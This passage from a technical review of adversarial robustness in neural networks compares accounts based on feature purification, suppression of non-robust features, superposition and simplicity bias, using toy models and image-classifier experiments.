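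The cosine also doesn't show whether a neuron lost a dense mixture, a single unrelated pattern or plain noise. To tell these apart, we would have to write the difference $w - w'$ in terms of the underlying patterns, and nobody has the true dictionary for photographs.

Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial phase as soon as accuracy matched that of the original adversarially trained network, usually before 50 epochs. They explain that with weight decay, neurons may otherwise drift too far, and two neurons can even swap roles. Stopping early is sensible if the aim is to find the smallest change that makes a clean network robust. However, the high cosines then show only that a robust network exists close to the clean one. They don't show that adversarial training normally ends up there, let alone that it does so from random weights.

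### What pictures of features show

In AlexNet's first layer, each neuron's weights form an 11-by-11 colour patch that can be viewed directly as an image. After clean training, the patches contain patterns overlaid with what looks like noise, and adversarial training removes much of this noise. For deeper layers, Allen-Zhu and Li start from a random image and take 2,000 gradient steps to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible, with a mild pull towards a plain background. This produces mostly noise in clean-trained networks but recognisable shapes, such as a car, in adversarially trained ones. The effect appears with all four attacks and increases with attack strength.

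"Feature Purification: How Adversarial Training Performs Robust Deep Learning" argues that the dense mixtures spoil the pictures of neurons in clean-trained networks, because a mixture of very many patterns doesn't look like anything. That is plausible, but the pictures are made in much the same way as an attack, by following the gradient with respect to the image. Adversarial training teaches the network not to respond to small changes along such gradients, so one would expect cleaner pictures from any robust network, whether or not purity made it robust.

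A noisy picture doesn't prove that a neuron is impure. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that researchers can get meaningful pictures from clean-trained networks by shifting the image slightly between steps or penalising fine-grained noise. A clear picture of a car shows only one image that strongly excites the neuron, which might also fire for a pattern that the picture leaves out.

### Rebuilding images and perturbations from features

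The sparse reconstruction experiments come closer to measuring purity. If a network's features are the true patterns of the sparse coding model, then a few of them should suffice to rebuild any image. Allen-Zhu and Li test this with Lasso, a method that looks for an accurate reconstruction with few ingredients. Given an image $x$ and a matrix $W$ of features, it finds the coefficients $c$ that minimise

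$$\|Wc - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ favours coefficients that are mostly zero. They used 100 images, tried a range of values for $\lambda$, and compared random, clean-trained and adversarially trained features. Clean-trained features allowed fairly sparse reconstructions, and adversarially trained ones allowed sparser reconstructions still. With AlexNet's adversarially trained first layer, the average reconstruction used about 4% of the available coefficients or fewer.

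They then rebuilt adversarial perturbations in the same way, always from the adversarially trained features. The theory predicts that perturbations against a clean-trained network are dense, because they exploit the mixtures, while those against a robust network must attack the patterns actually present. As predicted, perturbations against clean-trained networks needed many more features. The features could still express those perturbations given enough coefficients, with reconstruction error below 0.00005 for AlexNet and below $10^{-9}$ for the ResNets, so the difference isn't due to a limit on what the features can represent.

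This is better evidence for a dense mixture than a picture is, but the comparison somewhat favors perturbations from the robust network. Their gradients pass backwards through that network's first layer, so they are largely combinations of the same features used to rebuild them. Perturbations from another network are not computed through that layer. Rebuilding both kinds of perturbation from the features of an independently trained robust network would be fairer.

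### Passing purified features on to another task

Xing and colleagues ask whether a later task can inherit robustness from purified features without its own adversarial training. In the same two-layer setting where mixed networks can come close to the lowest clean loss, they prove that a network close to the lowest adversarial loss must have almost every neuron tuned to a single pattern.

Against pure neurons, an attacker can only weaken the patterns that are present, because the neurons for absent patterns are below their thresholds. In a simplified case where each impure neuron combines a fixed group of ten patterns, each present pattern activates a neuron that also responds to nine others, and the attacker can exploit those too. The attacker can then use ten times as many directions, which makes an $\ell_2$ attack about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as effective.

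The argument has also been extended to contrastive learning, in which a network learns without class labels by judging whether two inputs are versions of the same object. In a simulation with 1,000 patterns, about ten of them present at a time, the number of patterns per neuron was set by hand. Going from one pattern per neuron to ten barely changed the clean loss on pairs of different objects (0.740 to 0.742), but raised the loss under attack from 0.829 to 0.987, so the loss added by the attack nearly tripled. Pairs showing the same object were unaffected. Because the simulation involved no training, it isolates the effect of purity, although only on data that fit the theory exactly.

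In the experiment on real images, a ResNet-18 is pre-trained, its last layer is replaced, and only the new layer is trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. In the table, "adversarial" pre-training means clean training followed by adversarial training, with class labels.

| Pre-training data | Pre-training | New last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
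| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | Clean | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial | Clean | 32.3% | 13.1% |

With only its last layer trained on clean images, the adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 42.9%, not far below its original 49.5%. In the layer-by-layer experiment, clean training of several convolutional layers eliminated robust accuracy entirely. The two experiments use different networks and attacks, so the comparison is loose, but clean training seems to introduce much more vulnerability when it can form new features than when it can only reweight existing ones.

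The 10.9% figure also supports purification. If a clean-trained network already had intact robust features among its fragile ones, adversarial training of the last layer should be able to select them. It mostly fails, which suggests that the features themselves have to change.

Inheritance across datasets is much weaker. Xing and colleagues also pre-trained networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two other collections of small photographs. They describe the CIFAR-100 results as similar to those for CIFAR-10, but although the direction is the same for both collections, the figures are 11% to 13%, compared with 43% for CIFAR-10. Contrastive pre-training gives slightly higher figures, 18.5% and 15.0%, compared with 39.3% when it also used CIFAR-10. Their theory assumes that both tasks share one dictionary of patterns, and perhaps these datasets don't. The strong result comes from reusing the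 same images, so it is only a mild test of whether purified features are useful in general.

One side result counts against a simple link from purity to robustness. According to earlier theoretical work, random cropping and colour changes purify features in contrastive learning. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, contrastive networks trained without adversarial examples had 0.4% robust accuracy with these image changes and 0.1% without them. Either the changes don't purify real networks much, or the purity they produce isn't enough for robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that robust networks also need higher thresholds, so that an attack can't switch neurons on or off.

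### Strengthening some features and suppressing others

Li and Li (ICLR 2025) model the data differently and reach a different conclusion. In their patch-based synthetic images, the allowed perturbation is large enough to erase a class's weak, widespread pattern from a patch but too small to erase its strong, rarer one. A neuron's weights for a class are approximately $A\,u + B\,v$, where $u$ is the strong, robust pattern and $v$ the weak, non-robust one. Which pattern dominates the neuron depends on whether $A$ or $B$ grows faster during training.

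Early in adversarial training, $B$ grows roughly as

$$B \leftarrow B + c\,B^{q-1} \sum_{p} \beta_p^{\,q}\,(1 - r_p)^q.$$

Here $\beta_p$ is the strength of the weak pattern in patch $p$, $r_p$ is the share of it that the attack cancels, $q$ is an exponent determined by the activation function (3 in the paper's main case), and $c$ is a small step size. $A$ follows the same rule with the strong pattern's patches. In clean training every $r_p$ is zero, so the pattern with the larger sum dominates.

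The simulation has one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are $2^3 = 8$ and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$, so clean training learns mostly the weak pattern. Adversarial training begins the same way, because the attack has only small gradients to use when the network has learned little. Once $B$ is large, the attack (with a limit of 1.2) cancels the weak patches completely and $B$ stops growing. The strong patch keeps a strength of 0.8, so $A$ continues to grow and eventually dominates. The switch came at around epoch 150. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

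Li and Li prove that this process, starting from random weights and using a one-step attack, ends in a network that withstands every perturbation within the limit. That is as strong a guarantee as Theorem 5.3 gives, but the mechanism is different. Adversarial training here does learn new robust features, and it leaves the non-robust ones far behind. (Work on superposition raises a further possibility, that it drops some features altogether.)

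Purification and suppression predict different cosines between clean and adversarially trained weights. Under purification, the cosine should be near 1. Under suppression, it should be low, because in Li and Li's model clean weights point mostly along $v$ and adversarially trained ones mostly along $u$, which is perpendicular. The high cosines in the layer-by-layer experiment favour purification, at least for networks that start from clean weights and stop early. The fall in clean accuracy fits suppression more easily, because a real photograph without a clear strong pattern would become harder to classify once the network ignored the weak ones. Li and Li's theorem doesn't predict this fall, because every synthetic image contains a strong pattern.

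Their experiments on real images try to track robust and non-robust features directly. For MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they built two altered versions of each dataset. They adjusted new images until a trained network represented them in nearly the same way as the originals, using a clean-trained network for the "non-robust" version and an adversarially trained one for the "robust" version. They then tested other networks on both versions throughout training. Clean training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust images, while adversarial training improved it on the robust images and limited it on the non-robust ones.

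Li and Li's theory predicts this result, but purification could also produce it. An image built to match a clean-trained network's representation can do so through that network's dense mixtures, so a purified network would also do badly on it. The test shows that clean-trained and adversarially trained networks respond to different things in an image, but not whether the difference lies in a few separate fragile patterns or in faint traces spread across all the features.

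## Interference between features that share the same dimensions

Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures arise in a network with room to spare, since the patterns are perpendicular and there are more neurons than patterns. Features can also become impure because a layer has too few dimensions for all of them. Some of their directions must then overlap, so a later layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. Interpretability researchers call this unwanted signal interference. It is usually small on natural inputs, but an attacker can make many small overlaps add up. (A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, not the weight vector of one neuron.)

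### Why a network would share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect with a very small autoencoder, which is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input $x$ lists the values of $M$ features. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $M$, and then tries to recover it:

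$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Before the ReLU, the readout for that feature is

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j + b_i,$$

where the first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Representing one more feature lowers the reconstruction error whenever that feature is present, but its overlaps raise the error for other features. Without the ReLU, the reduction never outweighs the increase, so the best network represents only the $m$ most important features. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readouts to zero, which makes negative interference harmless when a feature is absent. A slightly negative bias $b_i$ removes small positive interference as well. If the features are also sparse, two overlapping ones are rarely present together, so the remaining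 error is small.

As Elhage and colleagues increased the sparsity, the network began to store extra features. It first arranged them in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension, and then in more crowded shapes. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. If the five directions have unit length, the first feature's readout has weights of about $(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$ on the five features. When only the second feature is present, at full strength, the first readout is 0.31, and a bias of $-0.31$ reduces it to zero.

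### How an attacker adds up the overlaps

The bias works because natural inputs activate few features at once. But an attacker can slightly raise every feature whose overlap with the target is positive and slightly lower every feature whose overlap is negative.

To see how much this helps, suppose that all $M$ directions have length 1 and are spread evenly over the $m$ dimensions. Mathematicians call this a tight frame, and it means that $WW^\top = (M/m)\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Ignoring the ReLU and the bias, a perturbation $\delta$ of the feature values moves readout $i$ by $\langle W^\top w_i, \delta\rangle$. For a perturbation of length 1, the largest possible movement is

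$$\|W^\top w_i\| = \sqrt{w_i^\top W W^\top w_i} = \sqrt{M/m}.$$

With perpendicular features it would be 1. It is 1.58 for the pentagon and 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Most of the 2.24 comes from the other 99 features, which contribute 4 of its squared value of 5, while the target feature contributes 1. An attacker can therefore shift the target's readout by 2 per unit of length without changing the target itself, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to make an absent feature look fully present. Natural inputs shift the readout much less. The typical overlap between two features is about 0.2, so if the signs of the overlaps are random, five unrelated features at strength 0.5 would usually shift the readout by about 0.22. A perturbation of the same length, spread over all 99 features with the right signs, shifts it by 2.2.

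Rearranging the directions can't avoid this. The average of $\|W^\top w_i\|^2$ over all features equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, divided by $M$. The $m$ eigenvalues add up to $M$, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which is the case for a tight frame. Any other arrangement of unit-length directions is at least as vulnerable on average. To be less vulnerable, a layer has to represent fewer features, represent them more weakly, or have more dimensions.

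The calculation overstates the attacker's power in one way, because it allows any change to any feature value. In an image classifier, the attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of features those changes can produce.

### Superposition and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their autoencoders with perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input. Gradient-based attacks worked badly because the ReLUs output zero on 99% of inputs, which leaves no gradient to follow. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition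 contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying the share of features present in an input from 100% down to 10%. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them and became more vulnerable. With the calculated attacks, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack that starts from a little random noise, the trend was similar except for a sharp dip in vulnerability where the features formed antipodal pairs. The formula $\sqrt{M/m}$ doesn't predict this dip, and Gorton and Lewis don't explain it.

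Varying sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, so it doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this, but argue that sparser inputs should make a network look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active to transmit an attack.

At a given sparsity, autoencoders trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs were more robust than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. Their average overlap between features was about half as large. Some were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the number of features per dimension can't fully explain their robustness.

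Gorton and Lewis count features by dividing the sum of squared weights by the number of dimensions, which assumes that every stored feature has a direction of length 1. A network with 64 such features gets the same score as one with 100 features of length 0.8 in the same number of dimensions. Adversarial training could therefore lower the score by shrinking all the directions, without dropping or rearranging any features. Shrinking would also reduce the measured overlaps, since halving every squared length halves every overlap. Gorton and Lewis found that ordinary and robust networks trained at the same sparsity had strikingly similar arrangements of features, as one would expect if shrinkage were a large part of the effect.

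### Evidence from robust image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0, 1, 3 or 5. When they fixed the number of directions per activation at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders consistently rebuilt the activations of more robust networks with lower error. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer and less crowded features should be easier to rebuild.

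That inference is weak, because reconstruction also becomes easier if each image activates fewer features or if the activations vary along fewer directions, even when the features overlap as much as before. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail might well change in these ways. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but they didn't test either of these possibilities. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude that untested confounds limit what can be inferred from this measure about the number of features or their interference.

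Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active on clean and attacked images. In layer 4, the last residual stage, an average of 126 features were active on clean images and 351 under PGD. This would be expected if an attack activates many features slightly and the effect builds up from layer to layer. Under FGSM, though, the layer 4 average was only 128. In the first convolutional layer, FGSM activated more features than PGD, with averages of 46 and 40, compared with 36 on clean images. But the increases could have another cause, because attacked images produce unusual activations and a sparse autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct any unusual activations. Comparing attacked images with other unusual images would help separate these explanations.

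The attack seems to work through the dictionary features. Stevinson and colleagues took a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and replaced its activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, one layer at a time. They used images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. With the reconstruction in layer 8, accuracy was 99% on the clean images and 1% on the attacked ones. If the perturbation had worked through something the dictionary can't express, the reconstruction should have removed it and restored many of the correct answers.

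### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues study a toy classifier with known features. Its input features are divided into $k$ groups, one per class, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum. One linear layer compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, and a second produces $k$ scores. Because the rule for the true class is explicit, they can check that a perturbation has changed the network's prediction without changing the true class.

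Their Proposition 1 gives the perturbation of limited $\ell_2$ length that most raises the score of class $b$ relative to class $a$:

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top (u_b - u_a),$$

where $W_e$ is the compressing layer and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The proof is short. The perturbation changes the difference between the scores by $\langle W_e^\top(u_b - u_a), \delta\rangle$, and an inner product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors are parallel. Input $i$ therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction $v_i$ and $u_b - u_a$.

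For example, suppose class 1 lies at $(1, 0)$ and class 2 at $(0, 1)$. If class 3 lies at $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change class 3's inputs. If class 3 lies at $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the best attack reduces the evidence for it by 1.4 times as much as it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2. This perturbation would seem arbitrary to someone who knew only the classes involved, but the geometry determines it exactly.

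PGD finds nearly the predicted perturbation. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a cosine of about zero with the predicted one.

These high cosines mainly confirm that PGD works, because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear classifier points in the predicted direction. Proposition 1 holds for any linear classifier, with or without superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. A gradient-free attack that changes the input at random and keeps the changes that work is a somewhat harder test, and it still reached a cosine of 0.55 with 90 classes.

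The controls are better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes ($m = k$), the network learned perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts in this setting, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. They then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy under perturbations of size 0.2.

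| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row adds classes as well as crowding, and having more classes may itself make a problem harder to solve robustly. But the number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, because robustness is higher with ten classes in five dimensions (87.2%) than with four classes in two (75.8%) or eight classes in two (11.1%). Crowding therefore does seem to cause vulnerability in this toy task.

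### Which attacks transfer

The geometry also predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. By Proposition 2, if the directions in two networks differ only by a rotation or reflection, the same perturbation is best against both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the directions were by changing the correlations in the data. When the inputs for different classes were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing up classes so that their inputs appeared together raised this to 33%. When a cyclic pattern linked all the classes, it rose to 98%. Training keeps features that often appear together from interfering, so in this case networks learned nearly the same arrangement each time.

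Allen-Zhu and Li's theory predicts that attacks should transfer even when the patterns are independent, because every network learns the same dense mixture. These numbers can't distinguish between the two accounts because the tasks and networks differ too much. Training both kinds of network on the same independent patterns would be a fairly direct test.

### The form of an attack and its success

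To study real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow linear layer, or bottleneck, just before the output of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. The dataset has ten classes, so their directions must overlap in a bottleneck of 2, 3 or 5 dimensions but not in one of 10. For each attack, the researchers measured how the bottleneck activations moved relative to the classes other than the original and the target, and how the perturbation itself was related to those classes. A high correlation between the two sets of measurements means that interference at the bottleneck predicts the form of the attack.

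The table combines these correlations with accuracies from the same paper, all for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 2/255. The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation between profiles | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
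| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Interference predicts the form more strongly as the bottleneck narrows, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.89. The same trend appears in two other architectures, ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer.

Interference at the bottleneck doesn't predict how many attacks succeed. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions removes the need for classes to overlap, but adds only 2.3 points of robust accuracy, and robustness falls slightly as a share of clean accuracy. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, rises with clean accuracy as the bottleneck widens, while robust accuracy stays nearly flat. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this difference that lost capacity is not what makes the network vulnerable to attacks. That is reasonable, but the same results are also evidence against interference at the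 bottleneck as the main cause. Presumably most of the vulnerability lies in earlier layers, and the bottleneck mainly determines which of the available perturbations works best.

An earlier, October 2025 version of the paper reported the opposite trend, with robust accuracy falling relative to clean accuracy as the bottleneck narrowed. In that experiment, Stevinson and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, froze it, and then added the bottleneck. Whether interference near the output lowers robustness may therefore depend on whether the rest of the network can adapt to it.

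### Attacks on features that do not overlap

The October 2025 version also describes a network that is vulnerable without any superposition. This network learns to add two whole numbers modulo $P$, as on a clock with $P$ hours. Each number is given as a list of $P$ values, with a one at the position of that number and zeros elsewhere. The trained network turns each number $a$ into waves, $\sin(\omega a)$ and $\cos(\omega a)$, at a few frequencies $\omega$, and combines them with trigonometric identities. It represents these waves in perpendicular directions and is 100% accurate.

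Stevinson and colleagues attacked the network by letting every entry in one of the two lists change slightly. The successful perturbations were waves at the same frequencies the network had learned, and none of them fooled a network that had learned other frequencies. For the input $0 + 0$, a perturbation built by hand from these waves succeeded at length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry.

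The network is fragile because each wave depends on all $P$ entries. A perturbation of length $\tau$, spread over the list in the shape of the wave, shifts the wave's value by about $\tau\sqrt{P/2}$. For $P = 100$, a length of 0.14 shifts it by about 1, the wave's full height. Like an attack on a dense mixture, this attack adds up many tiny changes. But here there is no impurity to remove, because the network needs all of those weights to calculate the wave. Training with certified robustness guarantees raised robust accuracy from 0% to 85% at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.005, but larger attacks using the same frequencies still worked.

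### Which features adversarial training drops

If adversarial training reduces superposition, the network may have to drop some features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which ones, using the same autoencoder as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. A feature counts as dropped if its direction vector is shorter than 0.01, so features would not count as dropped if all the vectors shrank moderately.

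In the first experiment, where all features were equally strong, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. However, Elimadi chose this range because adversarial training consistently drops more features there. At sparsities of 0.98 and above, both kinds of network kept every feature.

The second experiment had 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, whereas ordinary training dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training abandons non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and therefore less superposition.

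How the robust and non-robust features are defined more or less guarantees this outcome. At a sparsity of 0.90, the published code gives each active robust feature a value of about 5.7 and each active non-robust feature a value of about 0.19. The attack can be up to 10% as long as the average input, or about 0.94. About seven non-robust features are active at a time, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can erase them all, but even the largest allowed attack can't erase a single robust feature. "Non-robust" here just means smaller than the attack. In the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, a non-robust feature predicts a label, and this task has no labels, only inputs to reconstruct. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation for this reason.

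The strong features also matter about 900 times as much to the squared error, because they are 30 times as large. Any pressure to simplify the network would probably remove the weak features first. Weight decay might do this, since keeping 70 extra directions requires more weight and improves the loss very little. Random noise might too, since noise with the same total length as the attack would change each value by about 0.09, more than the typical size of a weak feature averaged over all inputs (0.06). Elimadi didn't run either control, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the loss of these 70 features is specific to adversarial training.

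The paper also reports that dropped features interfere more than those the network keeps. However, it gives the interference matrix as $WW^\top$, which has 20 rows and measures overlaps between hidden units, instead of $W^\top W$, which has 100 rows and measures overlaps between features. This may be only a misprint, but even with the right matrix the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the calculation first rescales the weights, and the direction of a vector shorter than 0.01 may be mostly left over from training.

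### Cleaned or dropped

One account of adversarial training is purification, in which the network keeps all its features. In the other account, the network drops some features, either because this leaves more dimensions for the rest or because the dropped ones are too fragile to be useful under attack.

The loss of clean accuracy in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments is hard to explain by purification alone, so it favours the account in which networks drop features. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network should lose accuracy when it gives up superposition, because it then represents fewer features. The best networks on RobustBench have since avoided much of this loss. This is only weak evidence against the dropping account, because larger networks with more training data may have room for enough robust features to replace the ones they lose.

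The high cosines between weights before and after adversarial training are evidence for purification, but they are not conclusive. Cosine ignores length, so a neuron whose weights shrank almost to zero without changing direction would still have a cosine of 1. Comparing the lengths as well would show whether some neurons had effectively disappeared.

A direct count of features would be the obvious test, and it gives mixed results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained networks and calculated an effective number of features,

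$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. If dropping were universal, $F$ should always fall. Instead, it fell by up to 60% in networks that had to separate ten classes, but rose to as much as twice its original value in networks with only two. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew by up to four times. At a quarter of the usual width, the growth in the deep layers vanished.

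Bereska and colleagues propose that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, and that those without it have to prune features. Pruning fits the dropping account. Adding features fits neither account well, because purification shouldn't change the number of features and dropping should reduce it.

$F$ may exaggerate the growth because it depends on how evenly the activation is spread across features as well as on the number of features. If one of 100 features accounts for half of the total activation and the other 99 share the rest equally, $F$ is about 20, and if all 100 are equally active, it is 100. Adversarial training could raise $F$ fivefold without adding any features, by reducing the network's reliance on a dominant one. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ only for comparisons, and say that telling whether features are new, modified or replaced would require a shared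 dictionary for both networks.

An autoencoder may drop features because an attacker can erase them or because too many features share its dimensions. In Elimadi's second experiment, the features are weak enough for an attacker to erase, much as in Li and Li's model of suppression, and they would probably disappear even if the autoencoder had 100 dimensions. The fall in superposition would then be a side effect that need not contribute to robustness. The first experiment is better evidence that crowding matters, because its features are equally strong and none is initially more fragile than the others. Repeating both experiments with 100 dimensions would show which explanation applies to each.

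### Two kinds of impurity

Dense mixtures and superposition have different causes and remedies, but both make a neuron or a readout respond to many patterns at once. An attacker exploits both by making many small changes.

A third kind of impurity is harmless in this respect. Shi and colleagues explain that neurons can respond to several unrelated patterns because the feature directions are perpendicular to one another but rotated away from the individual neurons. A rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, so the most effective unit-length perturbation for any one readout still moves it by 1.

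Dense mixtures and superposition increase sensitivity in different ways. In the earlier example of a dense mixture, with 10,000 patterns and about 27.5 present at a time, the mixture makes a single neuron's weight vector only 4% longer, so the most effective perturbation moves that neuron by 1.04 instead of 1. But every neuron contains the same mixture, so a single perturbation shifts them all the same way, and the whole score becomes about 1.8 times as sensitive. In superposition, the overlaps vary in sign, and each readout is more sensitive on its own.

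| | Dense mixture | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gradient descent adds traces of patterns that appear together | The layer represents more features than it has dimensions |
| Possible if all feature directions are perpendicular | Yes | No |
| Greatest effect on one readout, relative to a pure network | 1.04 (10,000 patterns) | 2.24 (100 features in 20 dimensions) |
| Removable without losing or weakening features | Yes | Only by adding dimensions |

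The last row shows why purification can remove the mixture and keep every pattern at full strength in Allen-Zhu and Li's model but not in a crowded layer. A layer with 100 features in 20 dimensions can't reduce its average sensitivity below $\sqrt{5}$ without weakening or dropping some features. If it drops 70, as in Elimadi's second experiment, the lower bound for the remaining 30 is $\sqrt{30/20}$, or about 1.22.

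Real layers may contain both interference from shared dimensions and dense mixtures, which form when gradient descent adds faint traces of other features to a neuron. The usual tools would probably miss the mixtures. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations on natural images, where thresholds stop most of the faint traces from activating a neuron, so it could find one clean feature per neuron even in a network full of dense mixtures. Widening a layer while keeping the data and training method the same might separate the two effects, because extra dimensions should reduce interference without stopping gradient descent from adding traces.

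## Simplicity bias and its effect on robustness

A network can be fragile even if all its features are pure, because it may rely on too few of them or combine them too crudely. Simplicity bias can cause both problems. It is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions, or to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. Many researchers use it to explain why large networks, which have enough capacity to memorise random labels, usually do well on new data. They disagree about its effect on robustness, partly because "simple" has several technical meanings and "robust" may refer to deliberate attacks, random noise or photographs from a new source.

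### How researchers measure simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, and positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so the classifier needs four pieces. Researchers can use this measure only if they already know what the features are.

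Another measure compares a network's sensitivity to low frequencies in an image, which are gradual changes in brightness, with its sensitivity to high frequencies, which are fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, blend one frequency band of a photograph step by step into the same band of another. They add up the changes in the network's score along the way and divide the total by the distance between the two photographs' versions of that band. Their measure is the result for low frequencies divided by the result for high ones, so a larger ratio means a simpler network.

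Sensitivity comes from the theory of functions on strings of bits. A function's sensitivity at one input is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For strings of 101 bits, a rule that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, a rule that returns the majority value has about 8, and a rule that checks whether the number of ones is odd has 101. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete version of smoothness, closely related to other measures of complexity such as the depth of a decision tree.

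Images need an adapted version. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, add random noise to one patch of an image at a time and count how often the predicted class changes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use total variation, which is how much the network's output rises and falls in total along a straight line between two training examples:

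$$TV(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2} \int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\, dx.$$

The last measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a function down. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate it from the speed of learning. They train a network on larger and larger samples and record how much worse each version predicts the next examples than the final version does:

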